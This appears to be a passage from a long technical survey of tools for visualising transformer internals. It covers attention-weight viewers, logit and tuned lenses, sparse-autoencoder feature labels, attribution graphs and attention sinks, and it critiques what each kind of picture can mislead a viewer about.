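BertViz runs in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and works with most models in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The user loads a model with the option `output_attentions=True`, runs it on a text, and passes the attention weights and the tokens to BertViz. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* specifies that the library returns a block of weights for each layer, with a table of tokens by tokens for each head. Without the option, the library doesn't return the weights.

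Current models often run on code that never stores these tables. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic method holds the full table in memory, which slows the model down. Faster methods perform the same computation in a different order. FlashAttention, for example, works through the table in small blocks, using fast memory on the chip. By default, the Hugging Face library uses PyTorch's scaled dot product attention (SDPA) function, which picks a fast method on Nvidia hardware.

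Users who want the weights therefore need the basic method, which they can select with `attn_implementation="eager"`. According to documentation added in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa* (2024), the library would switch to this method automatically, with a warning, if a user requested the weights while using SDPA. Setting the option explicitly is safer than relying on the switch, since the library changes often.

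Requesting the attention weights has sometimes changed what the model computed. SemanticDiff's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* records a 2024 fix for one such error in the code for Llama and several related models. The error affected the mask, which controls which tokens a token can give weight to. The fix included tests that SDPA and the basic method produce matching outputs when a user requests the weights. Users can do a similar check by running the same text with and without requesting the weights and comparing the predicted probabilities. If these differ by more than rounding error, the picture shows a different computation from the one they wanted to explain.

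Memory is the next obstacle. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 tables. For a text of 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes per weight, they take up

32 × 32 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 137 GB

For a sentence of 20 tokens, the same model needs less than 1 MB. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the memory, so a text of 16,384 tokens would need about 550 GB. BertViz's `include_layers` setting draws only chosen layers, but it takes effect after the model has returned all of them. Saving a single layer as the model runs would reduce the 137 GB needed for 8,192 tokens to about 4.3 GB, but a picture with that many tokens on each side would still be unreadable. The tool's documentation describes it as designed for shorter inputs and warns that long ones can disconnect a notebook running on Google's Colab service.

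The neuron view supports fewer models than the other two views because it needs queries and keys, which Hugging Face's library does not return. It works only with the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) that come with BertViz. This was still the case in mid-2026, according to Gitpedia's *Bertviz*, an automatic copy of the project's page.

For newer models, researchers can get the same numbers from TransformerLens, a library that can save any internal value of a model and supports more than 9,000 models. Before taking the dot product, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other recent models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. TransformerLens provides the vectors both before and after this rotation. Only the rotated ones reproduce the attention weights, so a neuron view built from the unrotated ones would show unit values that don't add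 up to the score.

Other recent designs change what there is to visualise. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them by how they keep information about earlier text. Ordinary attention keeps every token separately available. Sparse attention uses only some tokens, and recurrent mechanisms, including many forms of linear attention, compress the earlier text into one or more states.

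With sparse attention, a line can be missing from the head view because the mask excluded a token or because the head gave it almost no weight. Suppose a layer lets each token attend only to the four most recent ones. The mask sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly 0. The head view then shows no line from token 10 to token 3, just as it would if token 3 had been available but received a weight near 0. Before interpreting a missing line, a user should check which tokens were available to that layer.

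A layer that compresses the past into a state has no table of attention weights to return. According to its documentation, BertViz is guaranteed to support only standard transformers whose weights are available in the expected format. For a model that combines such layers with attention layers, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, BertViz could at best draw the attention layers. The user would have to keep track of their positions in the model, since the fourth row of thumbnails might show the sixteenth layer. TransformerLens keeps a list of these positions for an analysis that measures how strongly heads in different layers are connected and leaves out other kinds of layer. The layers BertViz omits also carry information between tokens, so two words may be connected even if there is no line between them.

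Attention weights can be hard to interpret from a picture, even when all of them are available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes attention patterns as usually diffuse, with every token giving some weight to every other. One remedy is to train the model further, penalising the number of connections it uses, until most of the weights are zero. This makes the pictures much easier to interpret, but they show the retrained model. Anyone who wants to use them to understand the original has to show that the two models work in the same way, and similar predictions would not be enough to establish that.

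### From one sentence to many

BertViz shows one input at a time, so users have to keep entering new sentences to find out whether a pattern is general. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann's exBERT (2020) brought the corpus search of LSTMVis to transformers. A user selects a token, and the tool finds tokens with similar internal vectors in an annotated corpus and summarises their grammatical labels. Dodrio (2021), by Wang, Turko and Chau, also works on one input, but it displays the sentence's grammatical structure next to the attention weights so that users can compare them.

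In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead plotted the queries and keys from many sentences on one map. They sampled 200 sentences from each dataset and recorded every token's query and key in each head, which gave about 10,000 points per head. They reduced each vector from 64 dimensions to two or three and coloured queries green and keys pink. The aim is to place each query near the keys it weights heavily. A grid shows the maps for all 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2, and users can click through to a single head and then to a single sentence, which the tool draws with lines as BertViz does.

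Attention depends on the dot product of a query and a key, which can be larger for a pair that is further apart. The query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the key (1, 0), which is in the same place, and 3 with the key (3, 0), which is further away. Yeh and colleagues made two adjustments so that distance would match the dot product more closely. First, they added the same vector to all of a head's keys, so that the keys and queries have the same centre. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, as in the example with (1, 0, 0, 0). Then they multiplied all the queries by a constant and divided all the keys by it. This doesn't affect the dot products, so they could choose the constant that made distance match the dot product best, with extra emphasis on nearby pairs.

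They checked the match by calculating the rank correlation between distance and dot product in each head. A perfect match would give −1, because the largest dot products would go with the smallest distances. The average was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. However, they appear to have used the distances between the full vectors. If so, the figures show that the adjustments worked fairly well but don't measure the match after the tool reduces 64 dimensions to two.

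Projecting the points onto a flat page unavoidably distorts some of the distances between them. In 64 dimensions, 65 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. The tool offers three projection methods, which distort distances in different ways. Principal component analysis puts two points in the same spot if they differ only in a direction it drops. t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve groups of near neighbours, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. One of the experts Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked how to know whether to trust these pictures.

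Two other features of the map could mislead a user even if the projection were perfect. The map combines 200 sentences, but a token can only give weight to tokens in its own sentence, so many neighbouring points have no connection in the model. Shifting the keys also changes the scores of different queries by different amounts. Distances can therefore help to rank the keys for one query, but a query close to its nearest key doesn't necessarily give it more weight than another query gives to a key further away.

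Some heads in layer 3 of BERT appear on the maps as spirals. When Yeh and colleagues coloured the points of one such head by their position in the sentence, position increased steadily from the outside of the spiral to the inside. In individual sentences, they saw that each token attended to the next one. Heads whose points form small clumps also depended on position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens typically attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word.

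These shapes were mostly the same across datasets, but one appeared only in some later layers of BERT and only for datasets of sentence pairs. Heads with this shape give the most weight to the start, middle and end of the text. Yeh and colleagues suggested that these heads can find the boundary between the two sentences, which would be useful for comparing their meanings. They did not test this, for example by moving the boundary away from the middle.

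Going back to individual sentences was the right way to check the shapes, because the sentence view shows the actual weights without the projection's distortions. But the sentence view can also distort. Many GPT-2 heads put most of their weight on the first token, so the tool lets users hide that token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. If a token's weights are 0.96 on the first token, 0.03 on a second and 0.01 on a third, hiding the first changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, which makes a connection with only 3% of the original weight look dominant.

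Yeh and colleagues also noticed from the maps that, unexpectedly, GPT-2's queries and keys stayed apart in some early layers even after the shift. They measured the vectors and found that queries were on average 4.59 shorter than keys across GPT-2's heads, whereas in BERT they were 0.41 longer. None of the experts they consulted could explain this. The difference doesn't depend on the projection, but it need not affect the attention weights. As the second adjustment shows, doubling every query and halving every key would change their lengths but not the weights. The difference may matter more during training. Yeh and colleagues cite later work in which training became unstable because queries and keys grew out of control.

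## Viewing transformer hidden states as words and as learned features

LSTMVis's line plots became hard to use above about 500 units. Gemma 2 2B, a small transformer that Google released in 2024, has 26 layers with 2,304 units each, so a plot of all its hidden states would need 59,904 lines. Selecting a phrase would leave fewer lines, but many of them would have no single meaning. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, units in language models are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A unit whose activation rises at "keys" might respond to plural subjects, musical terms and a few dozen other things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

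Newer tools translate the whole hidden state before drawing it, either into words from the model's vocabulary or into features that a second network has learned. The result is much easier to read, but users have to trust the translation as well as the drawing.

### Turning each layer into words

The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies a transformer's output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. They have the same length as the last one, so the matrix gives each token a score, or logit, just as it does at the end of the model. The method relies on the fact that each layer only adds an update to the hidden state:

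hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The last hidden state is therefore hₗ plus all the later updates. The logit lens leaves those updates out:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ)W

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, and W is the output matrix. Applying softmax gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state.

Alammar (2021) included this method in *Ecco*, a library that, like BertViz, displays its visualisations in a notebook. In one example, DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer model, is given "The keys to the cabinet", and Ecco shows how "is" and "are" rank after each layer. "Is" ranks higher after each of the first five layers, and "are" overtakes it only after the sixth. Alammar's article *Finding the Words to Say* (2021) asks whether the last layer is mainly responsible for matching the verb to its subject or only completes a process that runs through several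 layers.

The ranks aren't enough to decide this, because an earlier layer might already store the fact that the subject is plural in a form that the output matrix doesn't pick up. "Is" might also lead simply because it is the more common word. A comparison with "The key to the cabinets", which the article also uses, would help. If "is" led by the same margin in the early layers for both sentences, its lead there would not depend on the subject. Alammar recommends using such pictures as a starting point for hypotheses that researchers can test and falsify.

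*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Each cell shows the most probable word, with darker shading for higher probabilities. Users can also decode only what a layer's attention added, or only what was added by its feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

In the paper's main example, Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model, had to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and a 3. At the position where the 8 belonged, part of the grid shows "widet" for three layers, then "4", and then "3", which remains the top token until the output. This "3" jumped in probability one layer later than the correct digits did and ended with a lower probability. When Brunello and colleagues decoded only the feed-forward updates, they found an 8 in the fourth-last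 layer. They suggested that the model had computed the right digit there but failed to pass it on.

But an 8 could have appeared for other reasons, since it was in the input and was also the next digit the model wrote. They also noted that this feed-forward update made up 1.7% of the flow of information, compared with at least 1.8% for the other contributions at that layer, but such a small difference explains very little. They then replaced the "3" in the hidden state with an "8", and the model wrote 432348313, the right answer followed by an extra 3. This confirms that the output follows the word they put into the hidden state, but not that the 8 in the fourth-last layer was a lost answer. Strengthening that layer's own update would have been a more direct test.

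### When layers use different codes

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. Suppose the output matrix takes the score for "are" from unit 1 and the score for "is" from unit 2, but a middle layer stores them the other way round. The hidden state (0, 2) in that layer then favours "are". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "are" a score of 0 and "is" a score of 2, so "is" gets a probability of 0.88. A user would mistakenly conclude that the model favoured the wrong verb at this stage.

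*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the logit lens on BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two families of models from 2022. In more than half the layers, the lens's top word was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next one. The paper also compared the average probability that the lens and the final layer gave each word over a large body of text. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word near the top of the lens's list in a middle layer may therefore be there regardless of the text.

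Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

They train the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example with two units, A would swap them back. More generally, a layer's hidden states may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" compared with the next layer's, according to *Tuned Lens*, the software's documentation. On one passage, the tuned lens produced sensible words from GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21, but the logit lens did not. Training a full set of corrections takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

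Brunello and colleagues designed InTraVisTo to need no training, so that it would work on models for which nobody has trained a lens. By default, it mixes the output matrix with the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, using more of the output matrix in later layers. At layer 8 of 32, the mixture is three-quarters input and one-quarter output. This is convenient, but the way a model encodes information does not necessarily change at a steady rate from layer to layer. The tool also offers other decoding methods, and switching between them can change the words displayed, much as changing the threshold in LSTMVis changed the list of matches.

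A trained correction can go wrong in a different way, by predicting the final output from something that correlates with it but that the later layers don't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the hidden state that affected the lens most, erased each from the model's own hidden states and measured the change in the output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and they found no direction with a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is much better evidence than a few sensible-looking word lists. Even so, if the tuned lens gives "are" at an early layer, this shows that a simple formula can predict "are" from that layer, not that the model has finished computing the verb.

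Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to detect prompts that contained an added instruction to give a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine sets of questions. But a simpler method, which measured how unusual the hidden state was at one middle layer without translating it into words, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

### Features and their labels

Lists of next words are less suited to information such as whether the text is inside a quotation. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring features in the hidden states instead. It is a second network, usually trained on hidden states from a single layer, and it computes

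f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the hidden state, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. Suppose a feature has weights (1, −1, 0) and its entry in b is −0.5. For the hidden state (2, 0.5, 1), the feature's strength is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 3), the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, so ReLU sets the strength to 0.

The network then approximates the hidden state by multiplying the strength of each active feature by a direction learned for that feature, and adding the results to a constant vector. Training favours accurate approximations that use few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing, but the training does not guarantee this.

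Features come without names, so Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each one a label on a dashboard, along with passages that activate it and shading on the tokens where it is strongest. Another language model writes the label from some of these passages. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built *ConceptViz* on Neuronpedia's data for Gemma 2 2B, where each autoencoder turns the 2,304 units of a layer into 16,384 features. The user enters a concept, and the tool finds features with similar labels. It also highlights passages that activate a feature strongly but don't resemble its label.

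In one of their examples, a user searches for "plant" and finds a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One of the highlighted passages uses "plant" to mean a factory. The user concludes that the feature mainly recognises the word but is also linked to its botanical meaning. To check this, the user changes the feature's strength while the model continues a sentence about a beautiful garden. The continuation mentions more plants at a higher strength and fewer at a lower one.

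The factory passage is useful because the label alone would not have revealed it. The garden test is less informative, since a feature for the word and a feature for vegetation could both add plants to a garden. A sentence about a car factory would distinguish them better.

ConceptViz also draws a map of all the features, but it places them by the meaning of their labels, so a mislabelled feature ends up in the wrong part of the map and a search for its true meaning may miss it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tool depends on the quality of the features and labels. Twelve students gave every part of the tool an average rating above 4 out of 5, but their ratings don't measure how often the labels were right.

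### Tracing one output back

A hidden state can contain a word or feature that doesn't affect the output. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) try to show only the parts that do. Their tool treats the model as a graph, with hidden states as points and attention and feed-forward operations as links. It works backwards from a chosen prediction, estimates how much each operation contributed to the next hidden state, and drops operations that fall below an adjustable threshold.

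Clicking on a link shows which attention head contributed most. The tool also shows each token's contribution to the result next to the usual attention weights. In BertViz, an unimportant head can have lines as thick as any other's, because its weights still add up to 1. These contributions instead add up to the head's importance at that step, so an unimportant head looks faint.

Tufanov and colleagues report that their method is about 100 times faster than patching, which replaces internal values one at a time and reruns the model. But the graph is built from estimates made in a single run, and the paper doesn't test whether the parts kept in the graph affect the output more than the parts left out. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used the method alongside patching. The two methods' results mostly agreed. Tufanov and colleagues' method didn't need matched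 pairs of inputs, but it tended to pick out more generic components and larger circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead draw attribution graphs, in which most of the points are learned features. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate a model's feed-forward networks. When they replaced those networks with the transcoder in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the original model's prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80%.

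To study one prompt, the researchers remove the mismatch between the output computed from the features and the original model's output. They add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fix the attention weights at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly. The researchers point out that the features might still produce that output through a different computation from the original model's.

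In one example, the model has to finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from those to features that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by suppressing the features for each word in the original model, and the features for its initial weakened.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they keep only the points and links with the most influence on the output. For another acronym prompt, they report what different amounts of pruning cost. The completeness score measures how much of the influence on the graph's important points comes from features and input tokens that are still in the graph, and not from error nodes or deleted points:

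| Pruning threshold | Points left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 points are a lot to take in, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the parts they find most interesting. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour this diagram explains, because it often leaves out dull but necessary features, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. The numbers in the table therefore don't apply to the simpler diagram, which is the one most readers will remember.

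They tested the links between pairs of features by switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also changed features in both the original model and the version behind the graph. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so there is more reason for caution about long chains than short ones.

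Some design choices make the graph simpler but less faithful to the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other from layer to layer, which may be part of how the model works.

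The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed and do not explain them. In the acronym example, the graph shows hardly any influence from "National", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention weights. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of these weights to the graphs. Anthropic had already released code for making attribution graphs on open models. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as partly revealing the steps behind an output.

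*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs without a replacement model. It identifies the signals that make an attention head give weight to a particular token. Language models then write a label for each signal and judge whether it fits. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three. The share may fall because larger models use signals that are harder to describe, or just because the labelling method works less well on them.

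### Checking the labels

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that using language models both to write and to grade labels creates a closed loop, in which nobody may notice an error that both models make. In a typical test, the grader gets a label and some passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. A low score could mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Even a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature, since features from networks with random weights can also score well.

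Their tool brings people back into the process. For each of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it provides 20 passages, labels from three different language models and three scores for each label. Users sort the features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Autoencoder |
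| Well-explained | The labels match what the passages have in common | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | Labelling model |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Labelling model |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | Autoencoder |

Comparing features can reveal faults that people would miss by viewing each feature's dashboard separately. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Both features were labelled accurately, and the expert could see the odd boundary between them only by looking at both.

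Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features. They gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. In each session, about half the features were classed as well-explained and 43% to 47% as noisy. If that is right, most failures come from the autoencoder, and better instructions for the labelling models would not fix them.

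To check the results, one of the tool's developers spent about eight hours categorising the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the developer's categories using macro-F1, which averages performance over the five categories and has a perfect score of 1. The labels the experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those from the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29. Each expert's combined set of manual and classifier labels scored 0.37 to 0.41, slightly above the 0.36 for a set of automatic rules. The experts recognised most of the noisy features, but the rules identified only 10% of them and labelled most of the other noisy features as well-explained.

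Pooling the three experts' judgements raised the score to 0.62. But every feature in the test then had a label from at least one expert, so this figure doesn't measure performance on the other 16,000 or so. The classifier's low scores may also understate its performance, because the tool had deliberately sent experts many of the difficult cases. The check was still partly circular, because Claude Opus 4.8 categorised the same 233 features and the developer consulted its reasons before settling the final answers.

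The labels also influenced one of the three experts checking them. This expert usually read the points on which the labels agreed before looking at the passages, and later reclassified three features as well-explained. The other two experts formed their own ideas from the passages and did not show this pattern. Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to anchoring and recommend that users look at the passages first.

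A label is in one respect easier to evaluate than a line in LSTMVis, because it can be tested on new text. A feature labelled "plants" should respond to "fern" but not to "power plant". ConceptViz lets users type in sentences to test this, and one of the DECODE experts asked for the same function. But a successful test of one feature is little evidence about the thousands of others, or about whether the autoencoder has divided the hidden state sensibly. Before relying on a labelled graph, a user has to check the features, the labels and the links, and checking the links requires changing the original model.

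## What an attention weight leaves out

BertViz can display every attention weight correctly and still mislead a viewer about which words a head uses. The weight may fall on a token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output, or on a position whose hidden state already mixes several words, and a figure's settings can hide either problem. These errors arise before the wider dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions, and each can be at least partly corrected.

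### Attention sinks

In most transformers, a few tokens receive far more attention than their meaning would explain. Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2 gave an average of 57% of its attention to the first token of a sentence, and that some heads gave it more than 97%. They called attention to the first token "null attention". Part of it results from GPT-2's left-to-right design, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Even if every token spread its attention evenly over these, the first would get about 14% on average in a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly the average length in their corpus.

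Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a similar pattern in BERT, whose input format adds a separator token after each passage. They used pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with most pairs totalling 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators got more than half of the attention, whereas they would have got about 1.6% if BERT had spread it evenly.

Clark and colleagues thought that attending to a separator was probably a way of doing nothing. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. The researchers thought it less likely that separators gather information about a whole paragraph for other tokens to pick up, because a separator would then attend broadly to its paragraph, and separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. They also calculated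 how sensitive BERT's predictions were to small changes in each weight. From layer 5 onwards, where separators start to get a lot of attention, changing that attention made very little difference. The thickest lines in a picture of these layers may therefore be among those that affect the predictions least.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name "attention sinks" for the tokens that receive this surplus weight. It describes two small models that differed only in whether every training text contained an extra token to serve as a sink. In the model trained with the extra token, attention concentrated on that token, and the other early tokens received little.

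*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models cannot do some tasks without an attention sink. In the proof, a model reads a sequence with one trigger token. It must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gives a lot of weight to an ordinary token where the output should be zero, that token's value vector must be close to zero, or it would show up in the output. But the model needs the same value vector at the trigger to compute the average. It therefore has to put the weight on the start token, which always has the same content and doesn't count towards the average. A model with several layers needs a sink in at least one of them. With ReLU in place of softmax, all the weights can be zero, so the model can do the task without a sink.

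Some heads in large models behave in much the same way. Ran-Milo cites one in Llama 2 7B that attends to various tokens in code but almost entirely to the first token in a Wikipedia article. Anyone who viewed this head only on ordinary prose would think it did nothing.

How strong the sinks are depends on how engineers build and train the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. They measured the sink ratio, which is roughly the share of heads that give the first token more than a set amount of attention. The table gives some of their results, along with perplexity, a measure of prediction error:

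| Change to the model | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| A gate for each unit, which depends on the current hidden state | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One such gate for all heads together | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| A gate for each unit, the same for every input | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Heads with 8 units instead of 128 | 4.1% | 11.3 |

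A gate here multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the head no longer needs a sink to keep its output near zero. Gates whose values didn't depend on the text hardly helped, which suggests that sinks serve as makeshift gates. Sun and colleagues think that sinks also help heads focus on nearby words rather than distant text, and that models learn this mainly from predictions early in a text.

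They also tested an older suspicion that sinks are caused by the extreme values found in a few units of most sink tokens. These values reached 3,818 in the unmodified model. Changing how the model rescales its hidden states cut this maximum to 92, but the sink ratio was still 42.0%, so sinks don't depend on the extreme values. There may be no single cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce GPT-2's sink, and notes that other models have sinks without one or another of them.

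Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already found that gates work in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% overall and from 83% to 4% in one layer. (Sun and colleagues' similar figure of 46.0% is a share of heads, not of attention.) A gate shared by all the heads reduced the overall share only to 30.1%. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, saw no such drop in models with about a million parameters. The most likely reason is the size of their models, since gates worked in models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. They also describe Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses gates in its 24 attention layers and carries a compressed state in the other 69. Its developers published benchmark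 scores for texts of up to a million tokens, but no measurements of its sinks.

Gates make attention pictures look cleaner, but they also remove a clue that a head is inactive. In an ordinary model, an inactive head often attends to the first token, and experienced viewers learn to ignore it. In a gated model, the same head might show a convincing weight of 0.7 from "cabinet" to "keys" while its gate multiplies the output by 0.02. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was only 0.116. A picture of a gated model should therefore show the gate values as well as the weights.

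### The vector behind the weight

How much a token contributes depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives position j, and f(xⱼ) is the hidden state at position j after multiplication by the head's value and output matrices. BertViz draws only α. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measured the length, or norm, of the vector αᵢⱼf(xⱼ). Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The first contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the second contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is five times as much, but BertViz draws a thinner line for the second.

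In BERT, the weight and the vector's length often offset each other. For separators, their rank correlation was −0.69, so separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. Separators contributed little overall, as Clark and colleagues had suspected. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. However, common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but not smaller weights, so a line to "the" will tend to look more important than it is.

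*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token also has an unusually short value vector. Its key vector is short too, which should make its dot products with the queries small, but the token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Kobayashi and colleagues then compared the two measures on German-to-English translation, using test sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. They matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so most layers aligned words badly by either measure. This comparison tests only agreement with human judgement. The better argument for measuring contributions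 is that they include a quantity that the head uses and the weight leaves out.

The same experiment showed how easy it is to mislabel a row of attention weights. When the translation model has just read "a" and is about to write "student", its earlier layers give the most weight to "ein", the German for "a", and its later layers give the most to "Schüler", the German for "student". Labelling the row "student" would make the earlier layers look wrong, and labelling it "a" would make the later ones look wrong.

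The norm is also incomplete, because it measures the size of a contribution but not its direction. If one token contributes (0.4, 0) and another (−0.4, 0), both have a norm of 0.4, but together they add nothing to the output. A large contribution may also have no effect on later layers.

A sink does not always have a short value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention, and reports two kinds in DINOv2, a transformer that processes image patches. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same information to every patch. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention map. Replacing the value vector with zeros made little difference for the first kind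 but changed the model's final hidden states for the second. Gates removed the first kind and increased the second. The evidence comes from image models, but it is a good reason to measure a sink's contribution in a language model before dismissing it.

### Positions that mix several words

Even a large contribution may carry information from a word other than the one printed beside the line. By layer 6, the hidden state at "cabinet" can contain information about "keys" that earlier layers moved there. A head that attends to "cabinet" might be using that information, but the picture would show only a line to "cabinet".

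Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. In the simpler one, attention rollout, they first average the weights of all the heads in a layer. Each layer adds its update to the hidden state that is already there, so they give half the weight to what a position already holds:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the table of averaged attention weights. I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it links each position only to itself. Multiplying the tables A from the last layer back to the first estimates how much of each input token has reached each position.

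Take two tokens and two layers in a model like GPT-2, where the first token can attend only to itself. The second token's weights are (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and (0.2, 0.8) in the second. Averaging each with the identity row (0, 1) gives (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9). In the second layer, then, the second position takes 0.1 from the first position and 0.9 from itself. But 0.3 of what it already held came from the first token, so the first token's total share is

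0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

A picture of the last layer would show only 0.2.

Their other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow between two points. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the direct route from the first token carries 0.1. The route through the second position carries 0.3, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.3, so the total flow from the first token is 0.4. The flow from the second token is 0.7. The method calculates each flow separately, so the two add up to 1.1 and are not shares of a whole.

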